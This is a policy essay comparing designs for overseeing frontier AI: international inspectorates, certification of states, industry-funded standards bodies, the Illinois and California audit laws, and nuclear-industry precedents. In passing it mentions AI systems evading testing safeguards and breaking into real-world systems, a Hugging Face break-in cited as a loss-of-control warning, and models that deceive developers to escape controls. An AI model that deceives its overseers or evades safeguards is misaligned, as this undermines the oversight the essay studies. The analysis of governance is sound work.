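The best argument for a central institution is that, unlike in climate change, a single careless developer can cause the harm that governance is meant to prevent. Safety therefore depends on the most lenient country, and institutions that cover most developers but not all have not solved the problem. That country's government also has little incentive to act, because it gets the jobs and tax revenue while most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

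Suppose the United States and China would each give up some dangerous kind of AI training if it could be sure that the other had done the same. Neither will take the other's word or would believe a clean report from the other's testing institute, so both continue. Inspectors who answer to neither government could break the deadlock if both sides trusted them, even if they were no better at testing than the national institutes.

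Countries with no frontier developer have a further reason to want such a body. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Users in countries such as Norway and Kenya had no international body that could review the evidence behind the order.

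### Lessons from trade, climate and ozone

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) approaches its question through the record of older international institutions. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade governance is highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) dominates it, while environmental governance is spread across hundreds of separate agreements. A central AI body could be limited to the most dangerous uses of AI, or to computing hardware.

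Political power is one argument for a central institution. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental bodies have no such authority over each other, so one treaty can undermine the aims of another. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to amend the protocol.

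A central institution would be more efficient than several separate bodies, and easier to take part in. Each separate body needs its own secretariat, meetings and reports, and poorer states and campaign groups can't send people to every body. In AI, each body also has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are in short supply.

One argument against centralising is that it is slow. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Negotiations over a new technology tend to be hardest when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Cihon and colleagues thought AI closely matched both conditions.

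They also worried that a central body would be brittle, meaning it might fail before it adapted, and that it would give lobbyists one target instead of many. They conceded that a scattered system can also be dominated by powerful actors, who can afford to send delegates to every forum. A flagship institution that failed in public could discredit better proposals for years. One that survived without achieving anything might be worse, because it could prevent a better one from being created.

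It is also hard for an agreement to have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues count this trade-off as a reason to decentralise, because a powerful state that refuses a whole package may still accept parts of it.

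It is unclear whether coordination is a reason to prefer a central institution or several separate ones. A central body makes contradictory mandates less likely, but separate secretariats also talk to each other, and many separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, though that took decades. A central body might also deter forum shopping, but forum shopping can be useful. For example, campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines got a ban by starting a new forum.

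"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" ended with two recommendations. The first was to design any central body carefully, because a good one with a coherent set of issues could help, but locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The second was to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled gaps without being told to, since fragmentation was likely to continue for the time being.

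These considerations apply at different stages, so they should not simply be added up. Slowness and the breadth problem mostly concern setting up a central body, while political power and efficiency concern what it could do once it exists. Someone could therefore accept all of them and still think the institution worth a long negotiation. Whether there is time for such a negotiation is a separate question, and the paper was published before any of the systems that now worry governments.

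### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a statement which suggests that a fair number of governments find the existing bodies insufficient. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. The signatories make three requests:

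1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
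3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The first request is odd because a company can promise to test its models, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory. The third request is cautious. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the statement creates no agency or global testing regime and doesn't specify the thresholds. The third function, convening states, may be the most original of the three. If governments had a standing duty to meet, they wouldn't have to agree during an alarm on whether the situation was serious enough for a meeting.

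The official list has 22 names, including the president of the European Commission and two from Finland, its president and prime minister. It covers the Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave his reason in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, saying that the risks cross borders, so the safeguards will need international cooperation.

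The countries absent from the Dutch government's call on frontier AI control matter more than those that joined. They include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, but that text commits it to much less. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and a standard-setting institution would first need agreed limits.

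The statement stayed open for further leaders to endorse, and the UN Secretary-General welcomed it. Six days after the statement's launch, Singapore's foreign minister told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). A framework convention, like the UN's climate convention, sets goals and a decision-making procedure, and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The minister also suggested an institution for common technical standards.

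The UN's main vote on AI that autumn was on a Russian draft supporting the UN's existing scientific panel and dialogue on AI. A committee of the General Assembly approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported objections from the United States and the European Union, whose Commission president had signed the Call. Governments that want an international institution evidently disagree on whose text should lead to it. The Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December.

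Some signatories have also sent mixed signals. Earlier in September, G20 members unanimously endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, which urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Australia, Canada and Germany, all G20 members, signed the Call later that month. The two positions may be compatible if the principles apply only to national regulators, but together they suggest little determination.

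### Inspectors on the atomic model

In 2021, Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He set out the idea again in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security. Under the IAEA's bargain, states get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for promising not to turn it into weapons and letting inspectors check.

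The checking is largely accounting. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, measure what is there and compare the result with the declaration. They also leave seals and cameras behind. If the figures don't match and the state can't explain why, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

An AI inspectorate could follow the same steps. States would first agree on what to prohibit. Chesterman suggests weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. They would also set a computing threshold above which training runs fall under the rules. Each state would then declare its large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, compare the count with the manufacturers' sales records and examine logs of the chips' activity. For runs above the threshold, inspectors would ask for the developer's safety tests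 or carry out their own. The inspectorate would refer any serious discrepancy to a council of member states.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison holds up best for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, and training a frontier model requires a great many of them. In one of the reviewed studies, Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying past nuclear treaties, provided inspectors concentrate on hardware and engineers develop the methods in advance.

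Chips don't give off radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to find than a hidden stock of uranium. A thief can also copy a trained model's weights onto a few disks, and inspectors can't then find out who can use the model by counting the chips in the original data centre. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a limit on computation that covers dangerous models this year may miss them in three years.

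Inspections can also reveal too much. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex kinds worked only with close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. An inspector who only counts an AI developer's chips learns much less about its commercially valuable secrets than one who reads its training logs, but also much less about whether its model is dangerous.

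The politics also differ. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies build frontier AI. Chesterman thinks this may be the most serious problem for his proposal, because international organisations are poorly suited to including companies and often refuse to. He also notes that governments negotiated the IAEA while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt. The UN's scientific panel has called the July break-in at Hugging Face one of the clearest warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI, but a break-in at one company frightens governments less than the destruction of two cities did.

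The first attempt at international nuclear control failed, even after Hiroshima. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises, it suspected the plan would preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China would probably view a treaty that froze the present American lead in AI much as the Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan.

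Hatz's conclusion is more favourable to the comparison than this list suggests. Most of the works she reviewed use nuclear history to describe strategic problems precisely, to identify what to avoid, and to show that governments have seriously discussed radical proposals before. They do not treat the IAEA as a template.

An inspectorate would need states to admit its staff, developers to open their records and chip makers to hand over their sales figures. Its power would come mainly from rival governments' need for credible information about each other. Punishment, the last step, is the weakest. If the inspectorate had to rely on the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto any measure against themselves.

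### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and co-authors offered a different design in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would not inspect companies at all. It would certify jurisdictions, that is, states and the rules they apply on their own territory. The scheme has five steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
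2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, licenses the developers on its territory and makes them liable for harm.
3. The organisation examines whether the state's laws and regulator meet the standards, and grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to it.
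5. These trade rules can themselves be a condition of certification, so that no state can hold a certificate and go on trading freely with those that don't.

Civil aviation works partly in this way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Under the AI scheme, a state could choose how to meet the standards, perhaps through an aviation-style national agency or a supervised industry body like those in finance.

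Suppose a country loses its certificate because it leaves its one large developer unregulated. A carmaker there that uses the developer's model in its driving software can't sell those cars in any certified country. The carmaker could switch to a model from a certified jurisdiction, in which case the developer would lose a customer, or it could press its own government to regulate. Either response would put pressure on the developer without the organisation dealing with it directly.

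Companies depend on their government for a licence, governments depend on the organisation for a certificate, and the organisation depends on governments to penalise states that lack one. Emerson's account of power implies that the pressure on an uncertified state is only as great as its need for the certified countries' markets and supplies. The scheme would therefore have little force with two or three small members, but most exporters would have to take it seriously if the EU, Japan and Canada joined.

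The supply side may offer even more leverage. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Under "Chips for Peace", a similar proposal that Hatz also covers, participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold essential inputs from states that refuse to join. If the Dutch used this leverage against the United States, though, they would have to be ready for retaliation from a much larger economy.

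Trade penalties also create problems that the nuclear model avoids. Environmental negotiators left such measures out of their treaties for fear of conflict with WTO rules, so certified states would need a good legal defence, presumably on grounds of safety or security. Enforcement would also be difficult, since customs officers inspecting a car could not tell which AI model helped to design its brakes. The scheme suits products that contain AI much better than AI itself, because if a developer in an uncertified country publishes its model's weights, users elsewhere can download them without any goods crossing a border.

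### If the leading states stay out

The United States has rejected the idea outright. Trump told the UN in September that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and after meeting Xi Jinping he said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." In Emerson's terms, the American government thinks it needs little from a central body, so the body would have little power over it.

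China's position is less clear. Its ambassador asked the Security Council for a consensus-based global framework, The Irish Times reported. China accepts a UN role in oversight, but it has also founded its own intergovernmental AI organisation. An opinion article in the Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that Beijing has good reasons to refuse any slowdown, because it is catching up with American models and adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed on little beyond a channel for warning each other of incidents.

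Supporters of a central body can argue that it doesn't need every state to join at the start. The WTO grew out of an agreement among a couple of dozen countries, and trade penalties make staying out more expensive as membership grows. States' interests can also change suddenly. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe on 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed proposals that would normally have sounded naive. If a disaster made states similarly open to proposals on AI, it would help to have a design ready.

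That is a good reason to draft a treaty, but it doesn't make inspections in California or Hangzhou more likely next year. The Call's signatories have few frontier developers to inspect. Canada has Cohere and Germany has Black Forest Labs, but both companies are well behind the leaders. Until the United States or China joins, a central body could set standards and certify its own members, but it would have no authority over the models its members worry about most.

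### Weak rules that nobody can change

A body that admits everyone may end up with rules that suit its most reluctant member, and changing those rules could again require everyone's consent. Another objection is that a global agreement takes years, during which companies carry on as before. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, raised this objection to the Call. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by making developers liable.

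The two courses are compatible, since the European Commission can fine companies while diplomats negotiate. Careful drafting can address the worry about rigid rules. Cihon and colleagues list several devices, such as regular renegotiation, clauses that make a rule expire unless members renew it, and separate modules that states can join one at a time. Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so several times. But the protocol didn't cover hydrofluorocarbons, and adding them required a formal amendment. An AI treaty with the same mechanism could lower a limit on computation quickly, but might still take years to deal with a danger that its negotiators hadn't thought of.

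### Access and skill

A central body would start with no models or testers of its own. It would need access to developers' models, which METR has to request, and it would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies, national institutes and private evaluators.

Vincent Ostrom distinguished between providing a service and producing it. Applying that distinction, the body could decide which tests a model must pass and pay national institutes or private evaluators to run them. The IAEA does something similar when it sends samples to laboratories in its member states. The states that host the developers would have to compel access by law. Trager and co-authors avoid most of the difficulty because their organisation only needs people who can judge a regulator, though it then has to trust that the regulator can judge a model.

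Developers might also cooperate willingly. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the G7 leaders for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of risks and help nations to cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). His proposal did not include inspectors or the power to stop a release. Chesterman suspects that large companies ask for regulation partly in the hope of friendly rules that would strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. He would have good reason to suspect this if a central body relied on the same few developers for its testers, its access and its first draft of the standards.

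## The case for an industry-funded body or private auditors under state supervision

Supporters of supervised private oversight accept that any overseer will depend on the developers for access, and probably for skilled people too. They would let industry-funded private organisations do the testing and inspecting, under a state backstop, which is a public authority's credible power to step in when self-regulation or private oversight fails.

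The case rests mainly on skill and speed. The thinly funded American testing centre probably couldn't outbid OpenAI or Google for engineers, but an industry-funded body could pay competitive salaries and bill the developers. It could also replace a test as soon as new models made it obsolete, while a federal agency that wants to change a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. The government would keep the jobs that need legal authority, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable and punishing companies that exceed it. In Vincent Ostrom's terms, the government would provide the oversight and another body would produce it.

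The main danger is capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. An overseer that depends on the industry for money is obviously at risk, and the theories supporting such oversight differ mostly in how they try to prevent capture.

### Enforced self-regulation and tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described what they called enforced self-regulation. It works like this:

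1. A company writes safety rules to fit its own operations.
2. The regulator approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak.
3. The company's compliance staff monitor whether colleagues follow the rules, and must tell the regulator if management overrules them.
4. The regulator checks that the compliance staff are doing their job, and can punish the company for breaking its own rules.

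An AI developer might write a rule that no agent may have open internet access during a hacking test. Once the regulator had approved the rule, breaking it would be illegal. The developer knows its systems better than any official, so its rule is more likely to suit them. But the regulator has to judge a different rulebook for each company, and each company will try to write one it can easily follow.

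Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to start with persuasion and move on to warnings, fines and finally revoking a licence. Companies give way early because they know harsher penalties can follow, so a regulator that can only impose small fines will find it harder to persuade them.

Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that the conditions that encourage a regulator and a company to cooperate also encourage capture. Elinor Ostrom valued repeated dealings because they build trust, but an official who has trusted a company for ten years may stop checking what it reports. Their remedy, tripartism, gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator agrees to a deal that is too lenient, the group can expose the deal or sue the company. The group might be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite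 wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

Under tripartism, the Future of Life Institute might read the test results that OpenAI gives to the European AI Office, and sue if OpenAI had skipped a test it promised to run. Developers would object that each extra reader makes a leak more likely. This objection is serious when a report describes how a model helped to design a pathogen, but weak when the institute only needs to know whether OpenAI ran the test.

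### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require AI developers to buy oversight from a private regulator. The government would set the outcome regulators must achieve, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license firms whose methods can achieve it. Developers would choose among the licensed regulators. The government would check the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that did not achieve the outcome.

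Competition gives the private regulators a reason to invent better methods. One might build software that monitors a developer's agents continuously, instead of sending people to read documents once a year. A regulator could also hold licences from several governments, which would spare the developer a separate inspection in each country.

But the developer is the customer, so competition could also reward lenient regulators. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes, but the worst AI risks are very hard to measure that way. Suppose one private regulator leaves a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, and a stricter one halves it. The chance of no catastrophe over five years is about 95 percent under the lenient regulator and 97.5 percent under the strict one. A government that counted only catastrophes would probably see no difference between them,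 while developers would prefer whichever cost them less. Regulatory markets should therefore work better for common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, unless governments find something more frequent to measure, perhaps near misses or failures in surprise tests.

### A FINRA or an FAA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties.

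Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests an AI body funded mostly by industry, with enough money to attract leading engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would start by sharing those models voluntarily for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It might update the tests every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Later it would write secret tests of its own. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States.

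The advantage of starting voluntarily is that the body could discard bad tests before the law relied on them. But Hassabis's wording makes thirty days a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model two days before release. He sets no date for making participation compulsory and doesn't specify who decides when the tests are good enough. If developers have a large say in that decision, they may never judge the tests good enough.

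The board's composition is also unsettled. Hassabis wrote only that it would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, though TechCentral, a South African news site, described it as majority-independent. A board with two independent experts and a dozen company executives could meet Hassabis's description.

Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Competitors who made such an agreement privately could be accused of breaking antitrust law, so government supervision would protect the companies as well as the public.

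Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed a different arrangement in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he modeled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies aircraft.

| | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above set benchmark scores | Those trained with more than a set amount of computation |
| Main risks tested | Hacking, biological threats, deception | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research that speeds up the other three |
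| Who tests | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at first; later, failing the tests would keep a model off the US market | The government |

Amodei does not object to private testers, and mentions regulatory markets as one way to organise them. The two men disagree about who should have final authority and how soon. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants the agency to have the power to block releases from the day it opens. He would limit that power to the four risks in the table and add protection against political favouritism.

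He has some reason to worry about favouritism, since Anthropic had to switch off two models in June after the government used export controls against them. Under Hassabis's plan, the government and Anthropic would at least have had a published test to argue about. But as TechCentral points out, the plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so a determined administration could do the same again.

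FINRA and the FAA have both failed in ways that are relevant to AI oversight. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside their authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission missed it too, despite repeated tips. A body that tests AI models shortly before release might also miss how a developer uses them internally.

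The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, and the agency didn't properly understand the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes, killing 346 people. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it relied largely on Boeing for the information it needed to decide whether to do so.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator quoted in TechCentral, objects to Hassabis's voluntary stage. He notes that international standards bodies for banking and money laundering worked because breaking their standards had real consequences. He also thinks a process limited to companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act. Hassabis replies, in part, that developers will want the prestige of having a model classed as frontier. That may attract a young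 company looking for customers, but OpenAI has little need for a certificate showing that its models are advanced.

### No working body yet

The idea spread quickly. A contributor to Lawfare proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, and by June Google had adopted the structure in its policy framework. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

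The companies then began to plan a standards body themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic was therefore helping to plan a body much closer to Hassabis's design than to Amodei's. The planned body's name comes from a report by The Information, cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

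Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had opened or reviewed a model. It would also have lacked legal backing. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits or tests before deployment, but none has become law, according to Tam in *United States*. The White House Accord is voluntary.

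OpenAI's June policy framework asked for federal preemption, which would let federal law override state laws on the same subject. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American research group, complained that the framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on. If Congress passed preemption first, developers would be free of state audit laws before a national body could audit anyone.

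### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and, counting its affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. From 2028 such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that its model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An outside auditor must check every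 year whether the developer has complied.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, has an express right only to the redacted report, although the Act allows for the possibility that the state obtains a full one.

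This is close to enforced self-regulation, except that no official approves the company's rules. A developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and get a clean audit. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls but doesn't have to test the model or judge whether it is safe to release. The Act doesn't let the state use a bad audit to block a release.

The fines are low, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas the European Commission can fine up to 3 percent. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so campaign groups don't get the role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for them.

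Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident counts only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, so the July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified.

Even so, the Act could have effects well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws of Illinois, California and New York amount to a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. The Act also has something like the hooks described earlier. If the federal government adopts rules that Illinois officials judge equivalent, including compulsory independent audits, a developer may follow those instead, but breaking them would then violate Illinois law. If a federal agency wrote the Standards Authority's tests into such rules,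 Illinois could fine a developer that had chosen to follow the rules but ignored the tests.

### What California requires

California has done more to vet auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a normal market price, but those companies must not control them. The agency must also set out how it would suspend or remove any that perform badly.

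An earlier version analysed by the California State Assembly would have set up a separate commission for AI standards and safety. The final law creates no commission and expressly requires nobody to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI. A developer that does so gets one modest benefit. If someone sues it over harm caused by its model, the court can consider the audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

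The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, auditors must join a state registry before selling or carrying out an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with California law. They may not check their own work, and must disclose any important evidence they couldn't get. An audit firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from accepting a job with that company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars this only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start at the company the week after it ends.

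Illinois and California have each adopted part of a regulatory market. Illinois requires large developers to buy an audit but doesn't license the auditors, while California will vet auditors but doesn't require developers to use them. Neither state has set a safety outcome that the auditors must achieve, although setting outcomes is the government's main job in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A developer can at least combine the two by hiring a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit.

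### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of private oversight can point to the American nuclear power industry, where it appears to have worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

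The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, and every American utility that ran a reactor joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry. Each company's future therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country, however well it ran its own.

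INPO sent a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities to each plant every year or two. They watched the operators at work for about two weeks, then told the utility's chief executive what they had found and rated the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO didn't publish the ratings, but at a private meeting each year its president showed the chief executives how everyone's plants had done. Rees thought much of INPO's power came from the embarrassment of a poor rating in front of one's peers.

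The utilities also had money at stake. A mutual insurer they owned made INPO membership a condition of cover, and a plant's rating came to affect its premium. Federal law also requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute to the compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance can pay.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. A utility that ignored INPO risked having to deal with the NRC instead. The NRC could rely on INPO to closely monitor management and working habits, which are hard to write into regulations.

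Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC's tighter rules after the accident contributed to the drop, but Rees credited INPO with a large share of it.

INPO gave the public no role, however. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports that the agency held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, ruling that the agency could withhold information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. Utilities could speak frankly to INPO partly because of this secrecy, but people who lived near a badly rated plant had no way to find out about its rating.

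### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

By Rees's account, INPO repeatedly criticised the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s and took its concerns to the company's top management, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

INPO's influence then grew quickly. In early 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment that blamed senior management as well as the operators. The company's chairman and its president soon left, and the plant stayed closed until 1989. INPO had understood the problem years before the NRC acted, but it could not make the company listen until the shutdown. The NRC could close the plant, but INPO's judgement was especially influential in deciding what had to change before the plant reopened, because it came from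 people who ran reactors themselves.

The results were less flattering at Davis-Besse, the plant whose early warning had gone unheeded before Three Mile Island. In March 2002 workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole about the size of a football. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a thin stainless steel lining, never designed to hold pressure, was holding back the high-pressure water inside.

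INPO's inspections hadn't caught the corrosion, and neither had the NRC, whose public indicators for the plant looked good. NRC staff were worried about cracks in reactors of this type and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of 2001. After the owner objected, the NRC let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. The owner had also given the NRC misleading information about its earlier inspections of the lid.

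The two cases differ mainly in what the regulator knew. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had evidence the company hadn't volunteered. At Davis-Besse, INPO and the NRC both relied too much on the owner's account of the lid, so having two overseers added little protection. A state agency overseeing an AI industry body would need its own source of information, such as whistleblowers or a right to inspect without notice. If the agency read only developers' reports to the industry body, it would probably miss whatever that body had missed.

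### What AI developers share with nuclear operators

A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all AI developers, and they seem to know it. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, whereas American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so one in Pennsylvania lost no customers by helping one in Ohio. During Anthropic's shutdown in June, its users could switch to a competitor within minutes. INPO learned mostly from small failures, but a small failure at one AI company can benefit the others.

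Utilities also had a fairly clear idea of what good operation looked like, and could count emergency shutdowns to see whether they were improving. AI developers don't yet have an agreed way to count near misses. They could start counting without waiting for a law, though each would want to be sure that the others were counting honestly.

Frontier developers also have no shared insurance arrangement, so none has to help pay for a disaster caused by another's model. Congress could create a compensation pool like the nuclear industry's, which would give each company a financial reason to care how carefully its competitors work. But insurers would struggle to set premiums because there is little data on AI disasters.

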